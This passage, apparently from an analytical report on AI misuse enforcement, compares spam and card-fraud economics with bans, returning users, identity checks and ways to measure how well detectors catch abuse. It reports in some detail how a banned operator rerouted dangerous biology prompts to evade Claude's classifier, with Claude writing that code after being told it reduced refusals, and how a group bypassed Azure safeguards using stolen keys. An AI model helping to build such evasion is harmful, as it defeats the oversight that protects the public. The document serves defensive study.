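The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88. If the spammer kept half, as was common, he would have earned about $3.90 per million messages. Renting a botnet cost about $80 per million, so anyone renting one would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's owners probably ran the campaign themselves at a much lower cost. If that cost was $3 per million, a further 25% fall in sales would have made the campaign unprofitable. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet and estimate that the whole campaign earned about $7,000 a day. They warn strongly against applying their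 rates to other spam, since they studied one botnet and based their income estimate on 28 buyers.

### Finding the part that is hardest to replace

Besides a way to send messages, a spam business needs a domain name, a server for the shop, a supplier of pills or fake watches, and a bank that accepts card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced all these parts for spam sent between August and October 2010. They collected nearly a billion links, identified the businesses behind them and made over 100 purchases to find out which banks took the money.

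Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers weighted this figure by the volume of spam, though it is often read as a share of spammers' income. A seller who advertised heavily but sold little would therefore count for more than his share of the income.

A service that many spammers rely on is still a poor target if they can easily replace it. One registrar, a company that sells domain names, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar. Servers were also cheap and plentiful. By contrast, a new account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted spammers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggest judging an intervention by the cost of replacing what it removes, plus the sales lost in the meantime. They thought that banks in Western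 countries could update a list of blocked payments faster than spammers could find new banks, which would give defenders a rare advantage.

Credit card companies and owners of copied brands soon tried something similar. They bought goods from illegal sellers, traced the accounts that received the money and complained to the banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales networks for pharmaceuticals and software over two years. When an account disappeared after a complaint, the seller moved to a different bank in 69% of cases, compared with 45% when an account disappeared without one. However, the researchers' later purchases failed only slightly more often after a complaint, in 21% of cases compared with 18%.

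The averages combine two trades with different results. For counterfeit software, later purchases failed for 38% of the accounts with complaints and 18% of the others. For pharmaceuticals, the figures were 13% and 18%. The samples are small, since only 16 software accounts and 32 pharmaceutical accounts received complaints, and brand owners did not choose their targets at random. The researchers offer a plausible explanation for the difference. One software manufacturer had pursued every seller and every new account the sellers opened, so banks had little reason to take them back. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the sales programmes for such software had closed. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and pharmacies made more money.

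Moving to a new bank could also be expensive. Banks often withheld part of a risky seller's revenue to cover later refunds, and a seller who lost his account could forfeit over $1 million. Many sellers made too little profit to absorb such losses. Savage (2013), a co-author of all three of these studies, reports costs that left one spam business with a profit of 16.3% of revenue. A one-fifth rise in those costs, with no extra sales, would have eliminated the profit.

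Some pharmacies adapted by telephoning buyers to check that they were real customers and not investigators, while others spread their payments across several banks. McCoy (2016) reported in a talk that illegal payment processors were by then using ordinary anti-fraud software and shared blacklists to reject test purchases while letting real customers through.

### Card payments and the price of fraud

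When somebody pays by card, the issuing bank decides within moments whether to approve the purchase. It can consider the amount, the seller's country and type of business, and whether the billing address matches its records. Sellers can also run checks, such as comparing the buyer's apparent location with the delivery address. McCoy and colleagues found that even sellers of illegal goods screened for stolen cards, because fraudulent orders cost them money too.

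Banks usually transfer the money some time after approving a card payment, often in a daily batch, and the cardholder can dispute the charge for months afterwards. If the dispute succeeds, a chargeback takes the money back from the seller and repays the cardholder. The bank also learns from chargebacks which of its decisions were wrong, and can use them to improve its scoring.

Chargebacks are an imperfect record of fraud. Some arrive long after the purchase, and some come from customers who are merely unhappy. Criminals can also manipulate them. McCoy and colleagues cite research on sellers of fake antivirus software who used refunds to keep their monthly chargebacks below the level that would alert the card companies.

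Banks accept some fraud and charge for it. A low-risk shop might pay less than 2% of its sales for card processing, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly hold back another 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, because they have to cover the chargebacks if the seller disappears. A seller with sales of $1 million a month could then lose up to $600,000 if it were caught cheating.

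These arrangements help explain how the card companies in Schneier's example could tolerate fraud, since they could recover some of their losses and spread the rest over many customers. They could also choose which weaknesses were worth fixing, although fixing one can move fraud elsewhere. For example, a chip makes a copied card hard to use in a shop but doesn't protect purchases on websites where the buyer only types in the card number.

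### Speed on social platforms

Attackers on a social network can use each account they steal to reach the victim's friends, so an attack may grow within hours. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the system Facebook used against such attacks. In March 2011, the system made 25 billion checks a day on what users read and wrote. Checks that had to finish before an action went ahead took less than 50 milliseconds.

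The three engineers divide an attack into four phases: the attack goes unnoticed, Facebook detects it and prepares a response, the response works, and the attacker notices and changes his method. Facebook tries to shorten the phases in which the attack succeeds and lengthen the others. In one phishing attack, stolen accounts sent links to a fake login page. The system detected the attack in the eighth hour, and the number of messages then fell as the attackers lost the accounts.

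Facebook was willing to give up some accuracy for speed. Stein and colleagues would rather have a classifier with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They also choose signs of an attack that are hard for the attacker to change. Phishers whose messages had predictable subject lines could get past a text filter by adding punctuation. When Facebook began to use network addresses as a sign, the phishers had to send their messages through botnets.

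Another method was to hide the response from the attacker. A suspected phisher might still see his own messages while his targets did not, which gave him less reason to try something new. Facebook also learned a great deal from users marking messages as spam, deleting posts and rejecting friend requests. Attackers could submit false reports, so the system accounted for each reporter's past reliability.

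The paper, written by Facebook employees, does not measure how much abuse got through. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, Facebook said fewer than 1% of users experienced spam, but researchers built an attack that evaded the system and extracted private material from real accounts.

Fake accounts were a harder problem because attackers could buy them ready-made. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) describes an underground economy in which specialists sell the components of online crime and others assemble them. In an experiment with Twitter, researchers bought 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers for about $5,000, or roughly four cents each. They used these accounts to build classifiers that recognised accounts registered from the same templates. The classifiers flagged millions of accounts with an estimated recall of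 95%, and only about 58 in every million flagged were legitimate.

Right after Twitter suspended the accounts, 90% of those the researchers bought no longer worked on arrival. Two weeks later the figure was 50%, and the sellers had not changed their prices. At four cents an account, a buyer therefore had to spend only about 40 cents to get one that worked right after the suspensions, and about 8 cents two weeks later.

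### Testing the comparison

These defenders could tolerate some abuse because most losses were small and victims often reported them. The defenders could usually confirm what had happened in time to learn from it, and banks could reverse many payments. The table applies these conditions to the six kinds of language-model misuse considered earlier.

| Harm | Many small losses | Victims report it | Quick confirmation | Loss is reversible |
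|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and scams | Yes, though some victims lose thousands | Sometimes, but rarely to the model's provider | Hours to weeks | Sometimes |
| Copying a model's abilities | Yes, each answer is worth little | The provider is itself the victim | Often possible from traffic | No |
| Influence operations | Usually | Rarely; platforms and researchers may | Often slow and uncertain | Posts can come down, but people have read them |
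| Agent-run intrusion | No | Often, once they notice | Hours to months | Only in part |
| Sexual images of children | No | The child may not know | Yes, the image is the evidence | No |
| Biological weapons advice | No | Not before an attack | Possibly never | No |

Scams fit the conditions best because many are the same frauds that email services and banks already fight. Biological weapons advice meets none of them. A bank that misses a fraudulent payment may receive a complaint the next week and adjust its scoring, but a model provider may hear nothing for years after missing a weapons project, so it cannot safely treat the lack of reports as evidence that its monitor works.

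Even scam victims usually report to someone other than the model's provider. A person who receives spam can press a button beside the message, and the email service learns of its mistake immediately. Someone who receives a romance scam on WhatsApp cannot see which model wrote it, so they are more likely to complain to WhatsApp or their bank. Regular leads like the one WhatsApp gave OpenAI in the Cambodian case could give providers something like Facebook's steady supply of user reports, but only if each lead contained enough information to find the matching account.

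Payment companies also have a stronger incentive to act than model providers do. When a dishonest seller disappears, his bank has to pay the chargebacks. A model provider usually loses nothing directly if a scammer uses its model to take somebody's savings, and may even have earned fees from the account. Its reputation may suffer, and governments may intervene, but it doesn't have to pay for each case it missed. Distillation is the exception, since the provider bears the loss itself.

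Small losses also make it easier to test a defence. Facebook sometimes withheld a new rule from a small group of users and compared the results with those for everyone else. If people in that group rejected most of the friend requests that the classifier had labelled unwanted, the classifier was probably right. This test was acceptable because an unwanted friend request does little damage. A language model provider could not responsibly let a random sample of suspected weapons projects continue in order to find out which were real, so it would have to rely on staged attacks instead.

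### Would higher costs deter the same people?

The economics of spam applies most directly to abuse with thin profits. At $3.90 per million messages, a small increase in costs could ruin Storm's pharmacy campaign. A scammer who takes $2,000 from one victim could use it to buy 200 new accounts at $10 each. Slightly more expensive accounts would hardly affect him, but he would lose the whole $2,000 if a bank froze the transfer.

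A provider may therefore do more good by passing on what it finds than by banning the user. The dating-app studio could probably have replaced any one of its three models, but it also needed a way to collect customers' money. If all its apps relied on one payment company, warning that company might stop the business, while a ban from Claude would only inconvenience it. The software campaign suggests that the payment company would also have to refuse the studio's next account, as would other companies.

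People who want to build a weapon or influence an election may not expect to make a profit. Making misuse harder or more expensive helps only if they run out of money, time or patience. Clymer and colleagues rely on this in their safety case when they estimate how many days a novice will keep trying. Records of spam and card fraud are little help in estimating that number, because they describe people who stop when crime is no longer profitable.

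Facebook's advice to target whatever is hard for the attacker to change is useful even when the attacker has no interest in profit. Rewording a prompt is easy, while a weapons project cannot easily do without certain materials and laboratory steps. A monitor that looks for a series of questions about those steps, however the user phrases them, would be harder to evade than one that looks for the text of known jailbreaks. Hiding the defender's response would be difficult, though, because a language model's user reads the answer himself, whereas a phisher cannot easily tell whether his message reached someone else. The provider could deliberately give a worse answer, as Anthropic's safeguards did when Zhipu's staff tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but an honest user whom a classifier had flagged by mistake might rely on it.

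Providers of language models also have some advantages that email services lacked. Storm sent its spam from other people's computers, and email services received only the finished message. A model's provider may see much more of an operation, such as the Cambodian network's records of its workers' debts, and can cut off the user's access to the model itself. How much that hinders the user depends on how easily they can get another account or switch to another model.

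## Whether banned users come back

A ban closes an account, but the user can still seek access in other ways. They can open a new account with a different email address and payment card, or buy a ready-made one, as people do on social platforms. They can also use an API key stolen from a customer, pay a reseller for access, or switch to another company's model.

With some of these routes, the harm from a ban falls on other people. When a provider cancels a stolen key, the rightful owner's software stops working until they install a new one, while the thief may have several more. A reseller puts many customers behind one account, so a ban cuts off all of them, including any who did nothing wrong. Anthropic found that the account behind the grant application on orthopoxviruses belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Its operators logged in through the same proxies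 as an account farm that Anthropic had already banned.

How much a ban delays a user who comes back depends partly on how much he got from the account he lost. In the earlier example, a user needs 100 harmful answers, asks for ten a day and gets about 50 before the provider bans him, so he needs one more account. If that takes three days to obtain, he finishes in 13 days instead of ten. If the provider banned him at the first flag, he would average 20 answers per account, so he would need five accounts and spend 12 days obtaining the four replacements. If each replacement took a month, he would lose about four months. Bans therefore delay him substantially only if the provider catches him before he has everything he needs and new accounts are hard to get.

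This calculation assumes that the provider learns nothing from each ban. If it recognises his habits, it should catch each new account sooner.

### The chikungunya grant

The most detailed published case of a banned user returning is the virologists' platform, which Anthropic found in May 2026 after its classifier blocked the grant application on the chikungunya virus. The mosquito-borne virus causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The project aimed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic says the classifier blocked every exchange related to the request.

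The company investigated anyway, because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military institute. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform routed traffic through the United States to disguise their location and used a service with zero data retention to hide what they wrote. Its developers built it using accounts outside that service, some of them from resellers. They had added a competitor's model as a fallback because they knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their academic customers.

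Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform. It worked with partners to take down the relays that had disguised the traffic, and it told governments and the other affected AI companies what it had found. The operator returned within days. Within weeks he was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and his customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

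He also changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Before releasing a new version, he tested it with prompts that Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because he described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit descriptions of its results, which emphasised what the altered virus had lost rather than what it had gained. Anthropic infers from these descriptions that the researchers had gone beyond writing a proposal. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

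As far as outsiders can tell, the ban delayed the operator by a few days and made him pay for some new subscriptions. The classifier changed his behaviour more, because he rebuilt his service to keep dangerous requests away from it. But he sent those requests to other companies' models, and the classifier evidently did not block the editing requests.

### Copying with thousands of accounts

Anthropic's disputes with Chinese AI companies show the same problem on a much larger scale. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the 16 million exchanges described earlier. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that Anthropic later saw the same pattern at Alibaba. In its September report, Anthropic named the first three companies again. It attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 23 million to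 Moonshot between May and July. It also said that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up its own reselling service, apparently to collect other people's conversations with American models.

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign, which had over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. Anthropic says Alibaba used the exchanges to help train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent, or roughly 850 per account. The campaign used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

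In an earlier letter to American officials, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to Eastland in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the totals should not be added together. If replacing each account after a ban had cost $20, an invented but plausible price, replacing all 25,000 would have cost $500,000, or less than two cents per exchange. A company trying to match a leading model could easily afford that.

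Alibaba had no comment on the letter, Eastland reports. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the wider American accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that in an earlier statement about Moonshot, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had copied American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Anthropic bases its attribution on account data that outsiders cannot check.

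The law offered little extra deterrence. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. According to Eastland, two senators planned an amendment that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms for such distillation, but its prospects were uncertain.

### Other models and the people who sell access

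OpenAI has also seen banned operations return. In October 2025 it described new activity by Stop News, an influence operation of Russian origin that it had first exposed a year earlier. The operators were now using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. If an operation uses several companies' models, a ban by one company removes only one of its tools, and the operators may already have a replacement.

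Legal action against resellers can affect more abusers, because one reseller may supply many of them. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. The group had used keys stolen from customers to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, bypassed its safeguards and sold access to others. Buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

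After the seizure, members of the group speculated online about who would be identified, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. An ordinary ban would probably not have caused as much alarm. However, Microsoft has not shown how many of the group's customers found another seller, and a defendant in Iran has less reason to fear an American court than a defendant in Britain does.

### Identity checks

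New accounts are easy to get partly because providers often don't know who is opening them. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity with a physical government ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Anthropic's systems can require this when they detect signs of abuse, such as the resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country. Users who fail the check lose their accounts.

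To pass an identity check, a banned user needs a convincing forgery or someone willing to lend him an identity. Forgery may not be difficult, since the Cambodian scam network was already using ChatGPT to make false passports, but a live selfie makes a forged document harder to use. Resellers can also spread the expense across customers. If a borrowed identity costs $200 and the account serves 20 customers before it is banned, the check adds $10 per customer. Someone working alone would pay the full $200 and would have to trust the person who lent him the identity.

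The identity check may deter people more by exposing them to prosecution than by raising the price of an account. A user who has shown his passport knows that the provider can give his name to the police, but this will worry him only if he lives somewhere the police are likely to act. Someone with a stolen key avoids the check.

Identity checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no document the provider accepts, and others, such as a journalist in a dangerous country, may be unwilling to connect their name to their questions. Anthropic reduces the burden by checking only accounts that look suspicious, but its restrictions on whole countries are much broader. When the company examined 30 days of activity connected to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science that a rule against all 35 would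 have stopped.

### More access for verified users

Providers can also give verified users access that new accounts don't get. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individual defenders could verify their identity, and companies could apply for whole teams. OpenAI could send other users' requests to a less capable model if its systems flagged them as risky. Verified users still had to follow rules against stealing data, making malware and attacking systems without permission.

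In April, OpenAI expanded the programme and gave users in the highest tiers a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It warned that it might limit access where it could not see how customers used the model, as with zero data retention. The chikungunya case shows the risk, since the platform's customers kept using Claude through that kind of service.

Tiers make a ban harder to recover from because a new account no longer restores everything the user lost. A security tester who loses verified access has to regain OpenAI's trust under the same name, which is much harder than paying for another subscription. Providers can get some of this effect without checking anyone's identity. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal its reasoning. Distillers who replace a banned account therefore get a less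 useful one.

One drawback is that verified accounts become more valuable to thieves. Tiered access may also favour people with well-known employers over independent researchers, who can find it harder to show that they need it.

Verification helps least when a user's identity is genuine but his purpose is unclear. The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic banned had a credible institutional background, and the chikungunya work involved real scientists. Checking their passports would have confirmed their identities but not settled whether to help them. For advanced biology, Anthropic wants to judge the institution as well as the account. Someone must then decide which institutions to trust, and the military institute in the chikungunya application shows how a project's paperwork can obscure where the work will happen.

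### What a temporary ban can achieve

A ban can be worthwhile even if the user returns. The dating-app studio handled nearly 170,000 messages a day, so losing Claude for five days would have prevented about 850,000 messages, unless it had another model ready. An influence operation that loses its accounts in the last week before an election may not recover in time. A delay of a few days matters much less to a laboratory planning months of experiments.

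Returning users also give investigators more evidence. Anthropic learned about the chikungunya operator's new routing system and the continuing research from what he did after the ban. When Alibaba's traffic moved to other accounts, some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which showed that the companies shared suppliers. An investigator could then target the supplier instead of another customer.

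But a banned user also learns that something gave him away. If he is careful, he may come back better disguised, and the provider may then fail to detect him. Delaying the ban would let investigators map more of a network before closing it, although the misuse would continue in the meantime. For a biological project, the extra evidence would rarely justify that risk.

### Measuring returns

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That could mean 1.45 million people were banned once each or 145,000 people were banned ten times each, which would imply very different things about whether bans work.

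Providers could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how many banned operators they detect again within 30 and 90 days, separately for each kind of misuse. They would also need to estimate how long each return took, what it cost, and whether the user regained the same model and level of access. Averages would be misleading, because a few hundred determined users who always return would barely affect a figure that also covers a million casual rule-breakers who never do.

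Even carefully measured return rates would miss people who came back unrecognised. A banned user who seems to disappear may have given up, moved to another provider or returned under a better-hidden identity. Providers could check for moves between them by comparing indicators with each other. To check how easily users can return unrecognised, they could use the test in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, in which a team tries to get a new account, and record both the cost and the time taken. Criminals have options that such a team doesn't, so providers could also track what resellers charge for accounts. A lasting price rise after a wave of bans would mean that returning had become more expensive. If prices fell back within a week, as might happen when sellers have thousands of accounts in stock, the bans had caused only a brief shortage.

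## How well abuse detection works, and how one could know

Every six months Anthropic reports how many accounts it banned, how many banned users appealed and how many bans it reversed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
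| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but it is hard to say why. If the number of users, the share of them who broke the rules, and the detectors' recall each doubled, bans would rise eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). Only the last of those changes would be an improvement in detection. Anthropic certainly had more activity to monitor. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, up 1,206% from the previous year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

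The bans also cover more than misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic said they were for breaking its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. By January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, though it may already have been banning people for these reasons. A ban on a student who opened an account in an unsupported country and used it only for algebra could therefore be counted the same way as a ban on a scammer.

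A fall in bans is just as ambiguous. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in late 2024 and 37% fewer in the following six months. It may have stopped more fraudulent accounts at sign-up, leaving fewer to ban, or its detectors may have got worse.

Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material show how much a count can change as detection methods change. In the first half of 2025 the company used only hash matching, which compares uploaded images with a database of known ones, and sent 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In the next six months it also used classifiers, and the number rose to 5,005. In the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports, including 12,614 from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. The classifier therefore explains only a small part of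 the latest total, and much of the rest could be due to more users or more checks on what they upload.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, about eight times as many as Anthropic's, but no total for banned accounts. The two companies' report counts can't be compared directly, because the companies have different numbers of users and OpenAI notes that it may file several reports about one user or one image. For other kinds of misuse, OpenAI has counted networks, each of which could be a handful of accounts or thousands. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025.

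### What reversals can and cannot measure

The reversal rate can understate the rate of mistaken bans, because some wrongly banned users may not appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans, or 0.37%. That would be the share of bans that were mistaken if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, but only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the bans nobody appealed were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million mistaken bans in total.

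The true figure probably lies between these, since wrongly banned people have more reason to appeal. However, someone who loses a free account may not bother, and a persuasive scammer may win. Reversals per appeal also tripled from one period to the next. Anthropic may have become less careful about banning people or more generous on appeal, or it may have issued more bans that users can easily disprove, such as those for being in the wrong country.

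Even an exact count of mistaken bans would not give the false positive rate, because the provider would also need to know how many harmless accounts it has. With 1.2 million mistaken bans, the rate would be 1.2% if there were 100 million harmless accounts and 0.12% if there were a billion. Appeals and reversals give no information about recall, because uncaught abusers have nothing to appeal.

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) calculates this as $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

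The estimate covers customers whom Anthropic had identified as breaking its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). If those customers brought in only half the revenue from all rule-breakers, the real share would be 10% to 14%. Revenue is also an odd measure of harm, because a scammer with a free account adds nothing to it, while a rival laboratory that pays for millions of answers adds a lot.

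### A study of 832 banned attackers

Detailed records of individual cases can show what abusers do, which a count of cases cannot. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against computer systems.

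Guru and colleagues also gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Risk formulas in security usually multiply their terms, so a zero in any term makes the whole score zero. They chose addition so that an attacker with working malware but no known victim would still get a substantial score.

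Most attackers used Claude to prepare. About 560 of the 832 had it help write malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The main finding is that the share of attackers scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

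Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are becoming more dangerous and more numerous, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It could in principle explain all of it. Suppose there were 2,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 riskier ones in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 10% of both groups in the first half, it would catch 200 low-risk attackers and 100 riskier ones, so 33% of those caught would be riskier. If it then caught 25.5% of the riskier group in the second half, and still 10% of the low-risk group, it would catch 255 riskier attackers and 200 low-risk ones, and the riskier share would be 56%.

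How the researchers chose accounts could have a similar effect. They included only accounts with enough detail to map, and an amateur whom Anthropic bans after two messages leaves little. If Anthropic banned amateurs faster, the study would include fewer of them, and the remaining accounts would look more dangerous.

This selection could also distort comparisons between attackers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that using many techniques no longer indicates skill. That may be right, but unskilled people who tried one or two things and gave up would have been less likely to be included in the study.

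Some evidence suggests a real change. Attackers' use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. But those figures come from the same 832 accounts. Anthropic has since adjusted its detectors to look for the techniques associated with high scores, so a repeat of the study might show an even larger share of risky attackers even if attackers had not changed.

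Anthropic could test whether better detection explains the rise in the share of risky attackers. If it still has the logs from both halves of the year, it could run the same detectors over all of them and select accounts by the same rule. If the share still rose, better detection would be a much less likely explanation. The study is more reliable about what attackers can do, because a few well-documented cases are enough to establish that people have used Claude for live work inside a victim's network.

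### Reviewing conversations at random

Researchers can easily measure recall on labelled prompts. Piet and colleagues, for example, reported that their retrained classifier found 99.7% of the jailbreaks in their data. A provider has no complete list of the abuse on its service, so it has to estimate how much it missed.

One way to estimate prevalence, the share of all use that is abusive, is to have people review conversations picked at random, whether or not a detector flagged them. Facebook's claim that fewer than 1% of its users experienced spam was a similar kind of figure. If reviewers find 10 abusive conversations in a random 10,000, the estimated prevalence is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would then have an estimated 48 to 184 abusive ones a day.

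The provider can then check how many of those 10 its detector flagged. If it flagged nine, the best estimate of recall is 90%, but any recall from 56% to nearly 100% would be consistent with that result. To narrow the range to between 82% and 95%, reviewers would need to find about 100 abusive conversations, which would mean reading 100,000.

Reviewers can save time by reading more of the conversations that the detector scored as somewhat suspicious and giving each of these less weight in the estimate. In the hypothetical service used earlier to explain recall, the detector flags 1,089 conversations a day and misses 10 abusive ones. Suppose eight of those 10 score just below the threshold, among 5,000 conversations with similar scores. Reviewers who read all 5,000 would find the eight. But about 94,000 conversations with low scores would remain, including any in which a good jailbreak hid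 the abuse from the detector. If reviewers read 5,000 of those and found nothing, there could still be as many as 56 abusive ones among the rest.

Reviewers' mistakes distort estimates more when abuse is rare. If a sample of 10,000 conversations contains 10 abusive ones, and reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as abusive, they will add about 10 false cases, roughly doubling the estimate. Having a second reviewer check each apparent case would remove most of these errors with little extra work.

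The provider should look for scams by sampling accounts instead of conversations, because a reviewer can learn almost nothing from one affectionate message. Random sampling is impractical for the rarest harms. If one conversation in ten million were part of a real weapons project, reviewers would have to read about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one. Nearly all of those conversations would belong to people who had done nothing wrong and might reasonably object to a stranger reading them.

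### Planting test accounts

A provider with too few real cases can stage some by expanding an unannounced drill from one test account to many, each with its own payment card and network address. Because the provider knows how many abusive accounts it planted, it can calculate recall directly. If it plants 200 and bans 120, its recall is 60%, with a confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. Testers don't need to receive anything dangerous, since the provider can intercept the answers or testers can ask about harmless stand-ins.

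The same test measures response time. Suppose the provider bans 80 of the 200 accounts within a day and another 40 within a week, and never catches the other 80. The median time to a ban is less than a day among the banned accounts, but banning half of all 200 takes more than a day. A provider that publishes only the first figure will look faster than it is. It could even improve that figure by catching fewer accounts, because if it also missed the 40 slow cases, every ban would come within a day.

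Test results depend on which attacks the testers choose. If a monitor catches 90% of crude attempts and 20% of careful ones, a test divided equally between them gives a recall of 55%. If nine in ten real attackers are crude, recall on the actual service is 83%, though the careful tenth might do most of the damage. Publishing the two rates separately would be more informative.

A large number of test accounts can also give false confidence. If 200 accounts follow ten scripts, and the monitor tends to catch either all or none of the accounts that share a script, the test provides little more information than one with ten accounts. Testers should therefore invent their own methods where they can, and keep changing them. The team that tries to obtain new accounts in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could go on to test with those accounts and measure how long each one stays active.

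### Estimating the total from two lists

A provider with two separate ways of finding abusers can estimate how many there are using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch a batch, mark the fish, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a detector finds 400 abusers and tips from outside identify 100, of whom 40 are already on the detector's list. If the tips are a fair sample of all abusers, the detector's recall is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The 400 it found are then 40% of the total, so there are about 1,000. In symbols,

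N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the estimated total. The lists contain 460 different people between them, which leaves about 540 whom nobody has found. Allowing for chance, the total could be anywhere from about 800 to 1,300.

Providers could use tips they already receive to estimate their detectors' recall, the share of abusive accounts the detectors flag. When WhatsApp sends OpenAI a lead, or OpenAI sends one to Anthropic, the recipient can check whether its own detector had already flagged the account. A year of these checks would provide an estimate without anyone reading the conversations of randomly chosen users.

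The problem is that this estimate assumes the lists are independent, meaning that abusers on one list are as likely as any others to be on the other. Careless abusers are probably more likely to end up on both. Suppose there are 500 careless abusers and 1,500 careful ones. The detector finds 350 of the careless and 50 of the careful. Outside tips identify 11% of the careless and 3% of the careful, whether or not the detector found them. That gives 400 people on one list, 100 on the other and 40 on both, the same as before. But there are 2,000 abusers, so the detector's recall is 20%, half the estimate.

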